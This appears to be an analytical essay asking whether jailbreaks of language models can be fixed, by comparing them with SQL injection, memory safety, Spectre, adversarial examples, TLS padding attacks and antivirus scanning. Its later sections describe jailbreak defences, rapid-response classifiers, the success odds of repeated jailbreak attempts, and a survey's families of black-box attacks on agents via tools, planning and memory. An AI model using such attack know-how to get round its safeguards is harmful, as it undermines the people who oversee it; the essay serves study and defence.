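Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported the earlier score of 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to learn why such a simple problem was still unsolved, so they trained networks of many sizes on artificial data of varying amount and quality, and fitted curves to the results. From these curves, they predicted that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations,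 hundreds of millions of times more than their best network had used. That many operations would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time.

Such a long extrapolation can't be precise, and a better training method would change it. The methods in the same paper matched the previous record with 20% less computation. Still, judging by the curves, running today's method on a larger scale is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

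Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that ordinary networks are fragile because training rewards them for using any pattern that predicts the label, including faint ones that people ignore. If cat photographs tend to contain a barely visible texture, a network that uses the texture will do better on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can make it label a dog as a cat by adding the same texture to the dog's picture. The theory would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar pictures would learn the same patterns. It would also explain why robust networks are less accurate on ordinary pictures, since they have to give up some useful patterns.

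Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They estimated how many independent directions of variation exist within a network's region for a label, meaning the set of images it confidently gives that label. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network's regions had about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, whereas natural pictures of one kind of thing vary in only about 10 to 20. If the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, any picture of a dog is close to it. Across 18 networks, those whose regions extended in fewer directions were more robust, but even the most robust network's regions extended in far more directions than natural pictures do.

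This theory describes the fragility well but explains less of it than it seems to. To sample a region, the researchers started from random noise and altered it until the network gave a confident classification. If small changes are enough, the samples remain almost as varied as the noise, so the region's measured size may partly reflect the fragility it is meant to explain. The theory also doesn't explain why training produces such large regions, though the reliance on faint patterns could be the reason.

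Another difficulty is that the 8/255 limit is a stand-in for the real goal, a classifier that changes its answer only when a person would. Nobody has written that goal down as a rule. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues for the point that resisting small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. A sticker on a road sign changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, yet a driver still recognises the sign.

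The limit can also be too loose. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had got wrong. The three participants judged 727 of these invalid, meaning the picture no longer clearly matched its label. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else, and most of the participants made the same mistake as the network. If people labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test would be about 90%, close to the level at which the curves flatten.

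The study had only three participants, all members of the research team. They also mislabelled some of the unaltered pictures, which are tiny, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. Removing the invalid images raised the network's score only from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. The flawed limit therefore accounts for a minority of the remaining failures. The limit's larger problem is that a classifier with a perfect score could still be open to any attack outside it.

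SQL injection was easier in this respect because Su and Wassermann could define an attack using SQL's written grammar, and the definition covered everything an attacker might type. The definition of an adversarial example is just as exact, but it covers only some of the attacks that matter, and training cannot directly enforce it even against those. Rando and colleagues think language models are harder still, because there is no agreed definition of a harmful output and no natural limit on the input.

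### The case that the field did make progress

Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary, undefended CIFAR-10 network that had 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 47% by 2018, and later work raised it to about 71% and then 75%. The best robust networks now do almost as well on unaltered images as that undefended network. This is a substantial improvement on a problem reputed to be hopeless, and researchers measured it with a standard test that had already exposed many false claims.

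The attack papers deserve some of the credit, though cataloguing attacks improved the field's measurements more than its defences. Researchers learned from these papers to recognise misleading tests, publish their code and put less effort into defences that only hid the gradient. The idea of adversarial training came instead from the first paper on adversarial examples.

The recent standstill may also be partly due to a loss of interest. The robust models in Bunzel's comparison all date from 2024 or earlier, and Rando and colleagues describe a general shift of attention to language models. If few researchers are still trying to raise the leaderboard scores, the standstill is weak evidence of how high those scores could go.

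An attacker can still make the best classifier mislabel about 18 of every 100 CIFAR-10 images that it would otherwise have labelled correctly, counted as a share of all images. That is a large improvement if the attacked images are chosen at random, but it helps much less against someone who can choose which image to attack and check beforehand that the attack works.

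## Whether patching exploits one by one can exhaust them

Unlike image classifiers, ordinary programs have separate faults that developers can fix one by one. A program has a finite amount of code and so a finite number of vulnerabilities. If each patch removes one and rarely creates another, enough patching should eliminate them all without a principled fix.

Three quantities decide how far this can go: how many vulnerabilities there are, how many each patch removes, and how fast new ones arrive as developers change the program. Suppose a program has S vulnerabilities, researchers write patches for a share d of them each month, each patch removes k vulnerabilities on average, and A new ones arrive. The number left after a month is

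S − k·d·S + A

The number of vulnerabilities stops falling when removals equal arrivals, which happens at S = A/(k·d). If a program starts with 1,000 vulnerabilities, researchers patch 5% of them a month, each patch removes one, and ten new ones arrive each month, the first month ends with 960. The number eventually levels off at 10/0.05 = 200. The starting number affects how long this takes but not the final level. Developers can lower that level by searching harder, by writing patches that each remove more than one flaw, or by letting in fewer new flaws, for instance with memory-safe code.

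Patches can also create vulnerabilities, as Honeywell's corrections to Multics did. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) fitted a model to 39 flaws in the OpenBSD operating system and estimated that each fix introduces 0.15 new flaws on average. At that rate, clearing 100 flaws would take about 118 fixes, including those for flaws introduced by earlier fixes. The estimate comes from very little data, but the true rate would have to be several times higher to make patching futile.

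### The dispute over depletion

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), used a US government index of vulnerabilities to check whether people found fewer flaws in a program as it aged, which would suggest that the supply was running out. He followed one release each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, and found no significant downward trend in any of them. He then grouped 1,391 vulnerabilities by the year they had entered the software. Of the four years he tested, only 1999 showed a clear decline in discoveries.

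Pooling all the data did show a decline, but Rescorla knew of biases that exaggerated it. Even with that exaggeration, people took about two and a half years to find half of the vulnerabilities. He could not rule out that there was no depletion at all.

He went further and argued that finding flaws might do harm. Publishing a patch tells attackers about the flaw, and many owners are slow to install patches. Let p be the chance that attackers would otherwise have found the flaw themselves, C_priv the cost of attacks while only they know about it, and C_pub the cost of attacks after publication. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

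p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks cost a quarter as much as public ones, the probability p that an attacker finds the same flaw has to be above 1/1.25, or 80%. But when the supply of flaws is huge, that probability is tiny.

Rescorla limited this argument to new instances of known vulnerability classes, and thought that research into new classes and into defences might well be worthwhile. In a mailing list discussion of the paper that June, Ariel Waissbein told him that the benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes, builds a theory and finds conclusive solutions. Rescorla's data are not evidence against that hope, because he measured only whether the flaws were running out.

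Two years later, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* reported the opposite result for OpenBSD. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, 62% of which were already in the first version they studied. Reports of these older vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a model, they estimated that about 68% of the older vulnerabilities had been found and that the expected daily rate of reports had roughly halved.

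The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

- **Dates.** Ozment and Schechter traced each flaw through OpenBSD's version history to the release that introduced it. Rescorla had to rely on the earliest affected version in the index, which was often wrong because people tended to test only recent versions.
- **Choice of software.** Ozment and Schechter picked OpenBSD because its developers had long made a priority of finding and removing vulnerabilities. If reports had not fallen there, they would hardly have expected a fall elsewhere.
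- **Length.** The decline in OpenBSD became statistically significant only after about six years. Rescorla had around three years of data for FreeBSD and Red Hat.

None of these settles the matter. Rescorla thought the errors in his dates made old flaws look young, which should have created a false decline rather than hidden a real one, though random errors can blur a trend. He also had nearly seven years of data for Windows and Solaris and saw no decline. The choice of software is probably the most important difference. Persistent searching seems to have slowly depleted the flaws in OpenBSD's old code, but this is weak evidence about programs whose developers search less.

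Neither study could measure how hard people were looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, the number of people committing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A fall in reports may therefore mean that flaws are getting scarce or that people have moved on.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. The density of known flaws fell in both programs, but new code was not reliably safer than old code, so new flaws kept appearing. They warned that recent releases might look better than they were because some of their flaws had not yet been found, a warning that proved well founded for Firefox.

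### Estimating the supply from rediscoveries

There is a way to estimate the supply without waiting for it to run out. Suppose two teams search the same program separately. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws. Its 50 would then be half of the total, which makes about 100. In general, for teams that find n₁ and n₂ flaws with m in common:

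N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If the teams had only 2 flaws in common, the estimate would be 40 × 50 / 2 = 1,000. With so little overlap, chance would greatly affect the estimate. One more shared flaw would lower it to about 670, and one fewer would raise it to 2,000.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently, that the program does not change between searches, that people can tell when two reports describe the same flaw, and that every flaw is equally easy to find. The last assumption fails most often. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 900 that neither team's methods can detect. If the teams found 40 and 50 of the easy ones, they would have about 20 in common and would estimate a total of 100, when the true number is 1,000. Teams with similar tools and habits will underestimate the total for this reason. Teams that divide the program between them will overestimate it, because they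 will rarely find the same flaw.

Rescorla's case against disclosure depended on rediscovery being rare. When Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, people tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. The following year Ozment looked at the credits in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Of 182 vulnerabilities with a named finder, at least 14 (7.7%) had been found independently by two or three people before the patch came out. This is probably an undercount, since Microsoft may not have credited everyone.

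Ozment notes that a patch usually took less than three months. If 7.7% of flaws are rediscovered every three months, half would be rediscovered in a little over two years. This rough estimate is close to the fastest depletion that Rescorla's data allowed, and it makes an effectively infinite supply of flaws hard to believe.

However, Ozment also explains why discovery is not random. People use similar tools and concentrate on the same critical parts of a program, and a newly discovered class of vulnerability or a new target can start a rush. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 vulnerabilities in graphics libraries. His 7.7% may therefore describe the flaws that many people were looking for, and a much larger number may remain where few people looked.

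### What AI searches found in 2026

In 2026, searching for vulnerabilities took far less effort with AI models, which should have been a good test of whether the supply of vulnerabilities can run out. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April, announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla concluded that the defects are finite and that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all".

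Mozilla published the details in May in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. It fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Outsiders reported 41 of the 423, AI models found about four-fifths, and Mozilla found the rest with older techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of unusual input to see whether it crashes. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs in the original announcement as high severity, though it generally does not check whether an attacker could exploit such a bug.

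One bug was 15 years old and another was 20, so both were present throughout the years in which Shi and colleagues measured an improvement. Mozilla fixed about a quarter as many bugs in April alone as they had counted vulnerabilities over nine years. The two counts are not quite comparable, because Mozilla groups many internally discovered bugs under a single CVE entry. Still, the earlier decline clearly did not mean that Firefox was nearly free of flaws.

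Vulnerability counts rose at other companies too. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in credits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations and found 142% more in April, and 262% more in May, than the 2025 level. Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI cautions that much of the increase may come from the money spent on searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as widely.

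A jump like this cannot show depletion, because the first thorough search of a neglected area will always find a lot. What matters is how much later searches find. In May Mozilla said it had not yet reached the end of Firefox's hidden bugs, and the later numbers support this:

- At the end of September, updates to Google's Chrome and to Firefox together fixed more than 100 vulnerabilities, as Arghire (2026), in *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities*, reported.
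- In October, Firefox 159 contained 167 security fixes, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026), which credits OpenAI's tools with helping to find the bugs.
- In November, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously undisclosed Firefox vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some or all of these may be among the 167.

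So the April search left many flaws behind, or developers added new ones afterwards, or both. We can't tell which from the counts, and the later searches also used different models. The rediscovery formula does not help either, because Mozilla had already fixed the earlier finds, so the later models could not find them again. A better test would be to run two different models on the same unpatched version and compare what they find. Even then, models with similar training may miss the same flaws, which would make the total number of flaws look smaller than it is.

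The best evidence that vulnerabilities can run out comes from curl, a widely used data-transfer program and one of the most heavily audited. Its maintainers had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI infers that earlier tools had already found nearly everything Mythos could have. Repeated searching can apparently exhaust what current methods can find, at least in a program far smaller than a browser. A better method may find more, as AI did in Firefox after years of fuzzing.

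Mozilla also describes a change that did more than any single patch. Researchers had found several ways to escape the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox runs a website's code, by altering the shared templates that other objects in the browser inherit from. Mozilla made the templates unchangeable by default instead of fixing these exploits one by one. The logs of the AI searches later showed many attempts to escape this way, and the new design stopped them. This one change therefore had a very large k in the formula.

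### How far one patch reaches in a language model

Developers usually respond to a jailbreak by retraining the model or adding a classifier, a second model that screens inputs or outputs, because a language model has no faulty line of code to delete. Either fix may also stop jailbreaks that resemble the ones it was trained on, so one patch could block more exploits than it would in ordinary software.

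Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how far. They compared five ways to build a defence from a handful of observed jailbreaks. Their best method works like this:

1. The developer observes one example of each jailbreak strategy.
2. A language model generates many similar jailbreaks from each example.
3. The developer trains an input classifier to block them.

The researchers then tested the classifier on other jailbreaks. The attackers' success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new examples of the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 for jailbreaks that differed more from the training examples.

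This protection reaches much further than a typical software patch, which is a reasonable argument for collecting jailbreaks quickly. But the drop from a 240-fold to a 15-fold reduction shows that protection weakens as attacks move away from the examples. These figures also describe average success rates, which are a poor guide to worst-case robustness. Suppose a jailbreak originally worked 60% of the time. A 15-fold reduction would bring that down to 4%, and someone who tried 50 variants would still have an 87% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not fully independent, which lowers that chance, but an attacker can also learn from each failure and adapt.

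It is also unclear what should count as one jailbreak when estimating the supply. If two teams of testers write 40 and 50 jailbreak prompts, the teams may share no identical prompts, and the rediscovery formula would give an infinite total. If someone sorts the same prompts into six strategies and both teams have used all six, the formula gives a total of six. Software has a similar problem when several reports describe closely related bugs, but people can usually settle it by looking at the code that needs fixing. With jailbreaks, the count depends on how people choose to group them. New weaknesses can also arrive all at once, since releasing a new model replaces the whole system that earlier testers examined.

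Rescorla's objection to disclosure is weaker for chatbots than it was for the software of 2004. A company that runs its model on its own servers can update it for every user at once, leaving no unpatched copies after it fixes a privately reported jailbreak. This does not hold for models whose weights anyone can download, because the old copies stay in use. A rapid response can also begin only after the developer has seen the jailbreak, so an attacker who keeps one secret can go on using it until the developer notices the misuse or somebody else reports the same jailbreak.

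## Signs that separate fields that found fixes from fields that did not

To close Meltdown and make SQL injection rare in websites, developers had to go beyond patching individual exploits. In each case they adopted a rule that also covered attacks nobody had shown them. Readers of the exploit papers at the time had to guess whether such a rule was coming. Six signs could have informed that guess, though some are much more informative than others.

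### Six signs and how to check them

1. People can state the forbidden event without listing attacks. To check this, give the statement and a new incident to two people separately and see whether they agree that the incident breaks the rule.
2. New variants fit known causes. To check this, sort this year's variants using last year's classification. The sign is stronger if researchers can find a gap in the classification and build the attack that belongs there.
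3. Some part of the system can enforce the rule at a point that the attacker's input cannot influence. To check this, find the part that makes the decision and ask whether a cleverly chosen input could change it. A database that has already parsed its command passes. A filter that looks for dangerous words fails, because the attacker chooses the words.
4. A program can search for strong attacks with little human help. To check this, measure how long a false claim of security survives after publication.
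5. The fix costs little in speed or usefulness. Slowdown and lost accuracy are both measurable, but there is no natural limit for "little". Linux's developers left their defences against Spectre and Meltdown on by default, even though the whole set slowed Intel machines by up to 16%.
6. Someone can make the fix the default. To check this, count the organisations that would have to act, and ask whether a programmer who has never heard of the flaw would then be safe from it.

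### Four fields before the outcome was clear

The table shows each field's score at a date before anyone could know how the field would turn out. The scores are judgements, and several could reasonably be half a step higher or lower.

| Sign | SQL injection, about 2002 | Memory safety, about 2000 | Speculative execution, 2019 | Adversarial examples, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated without listing attacks | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly: small changes only |
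| Variants fit known causes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Enforcement beyond the attacker's influence | Yes | Partly: in Java, not in C | Partly: Meltdown, not Spectre | No |
| Automatic search for attacks | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Low cost | Yes | No | Partly: Meltdown, not Spectre | No |
| Someone can make it the default | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |

In January 2002, Anley wrote in *New SQL Injection Whitepaper* that at least half of the sites he had audited were open to SQL injection. By June, OWASP, a volunteer web security project, had published the rule against it in *A Guide to Building Secure Web Applications and Web Services*, which said that a visitor's input should supply values for a query and never any part of the query itself. But the guide's main advice was to accept only the input a form expects, and failing that to filter out characters such as the quote mark, so a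 reader could have found the right rule there and still adopted a weaker fix.

Researchers had hardly begun to classify the attacks. The survey *Web Application Security* drew mostly on websites, including exploit guides aimed at hackers, and found no proper scientific survey of the subject. Testing a form for the flaw took only a few seconds and required typing a quote mark, but getting past a good filter still required a person.

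Many programmers could already use placeholders in 2002. MySQL did not have its own prepared statements until 2004, but some of the drivers that connect programs to databases had long imitated them, according to Percona's *MySQL Prepared Statements*. Programmers who used PHP with MySQL lacked even these imitations, because PHP could only send MySQL fully formed statements until a new extension arrived, according to Database Journal's *Connecting and prepared statements with the mysqli extension*.

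Unusually for a security measure, prepared statements slowed databases only a little or even sped them up. Quartz 12h (2004), in *Bug #6419 missing options/tuning details for server side prepared statements*, complained that they made a database at most twice as fast, though this was only one user's system.

Memory safety looked less promising. In *StackGuard*, which introduced stack cookies, Cowan, Pu and colleagues observed that individual overflows were fairly simple to fix, yet the attacks continued and researchers had found hundreds of them. By then, people had sorted overflows by what the attacker overwrites. One category was ordinary variables, which attackers rarely targeted at the time but later exploited in data-only attacks.

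Java already checked that each access stayed within an object's limits. C programs kept no record of where an object ended, so a compiler had to reconstruct those limits to check every access, which could make a program more than ten times slower. C code also had too many owners for any one of them to make these checks the default.

For speculative execution, the classification of attacks was much more developed than the tools for finding vulnerable code. One search tool that Canella and colleagues describe flagged code even after developers had protected it. Another compared a program's memory accesses with and without wrong predictions, which is close to the idea behind the later contracts, but it could not handle large programs.

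Software had no good place to enforce a rule against Spectre. Earlier timing attacks had mostly threatened programs that compute with secrets, such as encryption software, so developers could harden those few programs. Spectre also exposed data that no program was using at the time. In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), who worked at Google on the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, found that a web page's code could read all the memory of its process despite the programming language's checks. They knew of no comprehensive defence in software.

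Chrome's developers therefore stopped relying on the programming language to keep websites apart and put them in separate processes. Canella and colleagues report that this used 10–13% more memory. The leak remained, but an attacker could reach less data through it. A real fix would have to come from the chip makers. Mcilroy and colleagues list six major chip makers with affected products, few enough that they could realistically adopt a new default.

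Researchers studying adversarial examples had a clearly defined problem, but it may have been the wrong one. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) called it a "toy game" and "not a current, applied security problem". The game limits the attacker to small changes so that the altered image can keep the original's label. A computer can then score a defence without anyone looking at the attacked images.

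That only works if "small" is measured well. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow found a 4 and a 9 that were 2.83 apart in straight-line distance. Random noise moved another 4 by 4.8 without turning it into a different digit, so the harmless change was the larger one by this measure. Researchers often prefer to measure the largest change to any single pixel, partly because it is 1.0 between the 4 and the 9 but only 0.3 for the noise.

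Evans (2018) argued in a keynote that the prevailing definitions of adversarial examples were probably not the right ones. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned whether the rules researchers assumed had much to do with real attackers.

The best defences were also expensive, because they usually lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Let q be the share of images that are attacks, g the accuracy a defence gains on those, and d the accuracy it loses on the rest. If all mistakes are equally bad, the defence is worth having when

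q × g > (1 − q) × d

For one leading defence on ImageNet, Goodfellow put the break-even point at q = 7.1%. So d/g was 0.071/0.929, or about one point of ordinary accuracy lost for every 13 gained under attack. The defence would improve overall accuracy only if more than about one image in 14 were an attack, and few websites expect that many. The true break-even point may have been higher, since a stronger attack would have reduced g.

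Attackers needed few new ideas because several of the defences had only hidden the gradient. Carlini (2021), in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, later said that defenders kept having new ideas while attackers could "just reuse one" of their own. A reviewer had even criticised his team's paper for breaking defences with existing techniques. An observer could therefore predict how a new defence would fail, but nobody could say with confidence why classifiers were fragile.

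### What the stalled field already had

If a "yes" counts as one and a "partly" as a half, memory safety in 2000 and adversarial examples in 2018 both score three. Android's developers have since cut memory errors from three-quarters of its vulnerabilities to less than a fifth, while progress on robust classifiers has become very slow. The total therefore can't predict whether a field will find a fix, so a forecast has to consider which signs are missing.

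Research on adversarial examples had three signs of a field that finds a fix, but it did not find one. It had stronger automatic search than any of the other fields. A company that ran a classifier on its own servers could have replaced it for every user at once. Within the toy game, researchers had an exact definition of the forbidden event. Automatic search exposed bad defences quickly but did not produce a good one.

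The field lacked a point of enforcement. A classifier has to process the attacker's image to label it, and nothing in the system can determine the label beforehand, the way a database can determine the structure of a command before processing user input.

Meltdown and Spectre are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same manufacturers had to respond to both at the same time. Meltdown broke an existing rule, a permission check was available to enforce that rule, and the fix was low-overhead, while Spectre had none of these advantages. All three differences made Meltdown easier to fix, so the comparison can't show which mattered most.

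A good classification of attacks seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for a lasting fix. SQL injection had a fix years before anyone had classified the attacks properly, and Spectre had an excellent classification in 2019 but did not get a fix. Classifying attacks still helps researchers see where to look next and which defences have gaps.

Memory safety shows that a missing sign can appear later. In 2000 there was no way to enforce the rule in low-level code without high overhead, and nobody could change the default. Rust later provided one, and Google controlled enough of Android's new code to adopt it. Engineers and managers can work on overhead and defaults. It is much less clear how anyone would create a point of enforcement for image classifiers, because it would have to ensure that the label changes only when a person's judgement would.

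It seems most plausible that a lasting fix requires a rule the field can state and a place to enforce it that the attacker can't influence. Once a field has both, how soon the fix arrives depends mostly on whether it costs little and whether someone is willing to take responsibility for it.

### Cryptography and the padding attacks

A pattern is easy to fit to four cases, so the signs are worth testing on fields that weren't used to choose them. Cryptography is a good candidate because published attacks have shaped its design rules for decades.

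TLS is the protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. Older versions often encrypted data in fixed blocks, typically of 16 bytes, and a family of attacks exploited what happened when a message did not fill its last block:

1. The sender fills the space with padding, whose bytes state how long the padding is.
2. The receiver decrypts the message and checks the padding. It then checks a tag, a short code that only someone with the secret key can compute, to make sure that nobody altered the message on the way.
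3. An attacker intercepts a message, alters a byte and sends it on. If the receiver reacts differently to bad padding and to a bad tag, the attacker learns whether the altered message happened to decrypt to valid padding.
4. A byte has 256 possible values, so roughly 256 attempts at most reveal one byte of the original message, and about 4,096 reveal a whole block. The attacker never needs the key.

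Serge Vaudenay published the idea in 2002. Developers responded by making the receiver send the same error message in both cases, but attackers could still measure how long it took to reply. In 2013 an attack called Lucky Thirteen exploited a tiny timing difference that remained after further repairs. This was another case of penetrate and patch, in which each patch hid one signal.

The principled fix is authenticated encryption, in which the receiver verifies that a message is genuine before using any of it. In one version, the sender computes an authentication tag over the encrypted text, and the receiver checks the tag before decrypting. An altered message is then rejected before it reaches the code that handles padding. With a 128-bit tag, a random forgery passes with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. For well-designed schemes, cryptographers can prove that anyone who breaks the scheme could also break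 the underlying cipher.

As with SQL injection, the fix was older than most of the exploits. In 2000, Mihir Bellare and Chanathip Namprempre compared the possible orders of encrypting and tagging and showed that encrypting first was the safe choice in general. The padding attacks mainly persuaded TLS's maintainers that their chosen order was a real danger.

When Levillain (2016) studied TLS and its predecessor SSL in *Une étude de l’écosystème TLS*, the protocols were already 20 years old, and their maintainers had mostly reacted to attacks after they were published. For TLS 1.3, released in 2018, the maintainers invited researchers to analyse the design before anyone deployed it, and they allowed only authenticated encryption. *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026), a best-practice document for internet engineers, cites the protocol's "comprehensive security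 proofs" as a reason to require it in new protocols.

Old equipment is still a problem, as it was with SQL injection. *TLS 1.2 Update for Long-term Support (LTS)* (Gutmann, August 2026) proposes repairs to the previous version of TLS for systems that may go a decade between updates.

The case fits the pattern well. Cryptographers could state the rule, the receiver could enforce it before doing anything else with the attacker's data, the burden was small, and a standards body and a few browser makers could set the default. Automatic search played little part in the original discovery, so a field with proofs can apparently do without it. But a proof covers only the design and rests on assumptions about the underlying cipher. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 was an ordinary memory error that leaked secrets from servers running TLS, and no proof about encryption would have ruled it out.

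In his 2021 talk Carlini asked whether machine learning was where cryptography had been in the 1990s, with the proofs still to come. His answer was "maybe not", and one of his reasons was how much failure each field tolerates. He took the figures from Evans:

| Field | Attacker's success rate that counts as secure | Rate that counts as broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| Computer systems | 2⁻³² (about 1 in 4 billion) | 2⁻²⁰ (about 1 in a million) |
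| Machine learning | 2⁻¹ (1 in 2) | 2⁰ (every time) |

The last row is partly a joke, but it is close to accurate, since adversarial training kept about 47% accuracy under attack in 2018. Carlini thought the better comparison was cryptography before the 1940s, when Claude Shannon defined secrecy mathematically. Until then, cipher designers knew many ways to break ciphers but had no exact definition of what a good one should achieve.

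### Antivirus software and containment without a fix

Antivirus software is harder to classify as a field that found a fix or one that did not. A traditional scanner compares files with signatures, which are patterns taken from malicious programs the vendor has already examined. A signature can catch the original program and close relatives, but a sufficiently different program gets through until the vendor obtains a copy and sends out an update.

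A perfect detector is impossible. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs, and then argued by contradiction:

1. Suppose a procedure D correctly decides, for every program, whether it is a virus.
2. Write a program P that runs D on P itself.
3. If D answers that P is a virus, P does nothing. If D answers that P is harmless, P infects other programs.
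4. D is wrong in both cases, so no such procedure exists.

Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list related problems that are undecidable in the same sense, including whether a program has hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. They also note that the number of malicious programs security companies encounter multiplies every year.

The theorem rules out a detector that always answers and is never wrong, but not one that sometimes raises a false alarm. A computer that runs only programs from an approved list can stop every unknown virus without deciding what any of them does, but its owner can't run anything else. Cohen recognised this trade-off, since he thought prevention might be infeasible if people wanted widespread sharing. In *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), he claimed only that defence is infeasible for large classes of systems. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans,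 2017) likewise points out that a problem can be impossible in theory without being hopeless, and recommends aiming for solutions that work well in practice.

Someone applying these signs to antivirus scanning would have correctly predicted that signatures would never put an end to malware. The scanner checks a file that the attacker wrote and can rewrite. Automatic search helps the attacker, who can buy the same scanner and test new versions against it. There is also no general rule to enforce if the scanner must catch all harmful programs, not just self-copying ones, because a user may want a program that erases a disk.

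Yet people went on using computers and installing software from strangers. One reason is that a reactive defence can limit an attack that spreads. Suppose an infection starts on one machine, doubles every six hours, and stops when the vendor sends out a signature. The infection reaches 16 machines if the signature takes one day and 4,096 if it takes three. The faster vendor prevents more than 99% of the infections that the slower one allows, even if it is no better at recognising new viruses.

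It is hard to measure how much damage scanners prevented, because operating systems also became harder to infect over the same years. The argument also holds only if the attack is widespread and has few early victims. Scanners offer little protection against a program written for one victim, since the vendor may never see a copy. Containment is still a real third outcome, and the six signs don't capture it, because they don't measure how much harm a successful attack does or how quickly anyone can respond.

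### Six fields with known outcomes

Even if each sign is scored only as present or absent, six signs allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Six fields cover at most six of them, so many other explanations would fit equally well. Cryptography and antivirus are also weaker tests than they appear, because their outcomes were known before anyone scored them. In a fairer test, several people would score fields using papers published before a cut-off date, without knowing which fields later found a fix.

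People disagree about what counts as a fix. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) lists bounds checks and non-executable data as the remedies that fixed buffer overflows, but attackers got around non-executable data by reusing the program's own code. Buffer overflows were fixed in the 2000s if we accept that list, but they are still not fixed if the errors themselves have to disappear.

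The starting date is just as uncertain. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) puts about three decades between the discovery of buffer overflows and mature defences, and adds that safe languages are still replacing unsafe code. *Prevention and Detection of Stack Buffer Overflow Attacks* (Kuperman, Brodley and colleagues, 2005) traces discussion of the flaw to the 1960s, which would make the wait much longer.

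These delays make it risky to call any young field stalled. Buffer overflows became notorious in 1988 with the Morris worm, an early program that spread itself across the internet. Thirteen years later, in 2001, the list of exploits was long, attackers were getting around a series of mitigations, and C had no practical fix. Researchers have now studied adversarial examples for thirteen years too. However, by 2001 Java already enforced the rule against writing outside a buffer, whereas the nearest equivalent for images, randomised smoothing, guarantees that a classifier's answer will stay the same only if the changes to the image are very small.

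## What the jailbreak literature contains and why it keeps growing

Jailbreak research is only about four years old, but its catalogue is already large. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for work from 2022 up to August 2026 and found 271 candidate attacks and 88 candidate defences. After removing duplicates and off-topic work, they kept 116 attacks and 63 defences.

These are counts of published methods, and several of the methods are small changes to the same technique, so the number of separate weaknesses could be much smaller. One entry is a collection of jailbreaks that people had posted online. The survey leaves out prompt injection unless it makes a model break a safety policy.

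### The families of attack

Mia and colleagues first divide the attacks by what the attacker can see. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the responses, while a white-box attacker can also inspect the numbers inside the model. Several of the attack families concern agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser.

| Access | Family | What the attacker manipulates or uses |
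|---|---|---|
| Black-box | User | The request itself, for instance by disguising it or spreading it over a long conversation |
| Black-box | Planning and reasoning | The way the model divides a task into steps or reasons about it |
| Black-box | Tools | The actions an agent takes outside the conversation |
| Black-box | Memory | Information that an agent stores and retrieves later |
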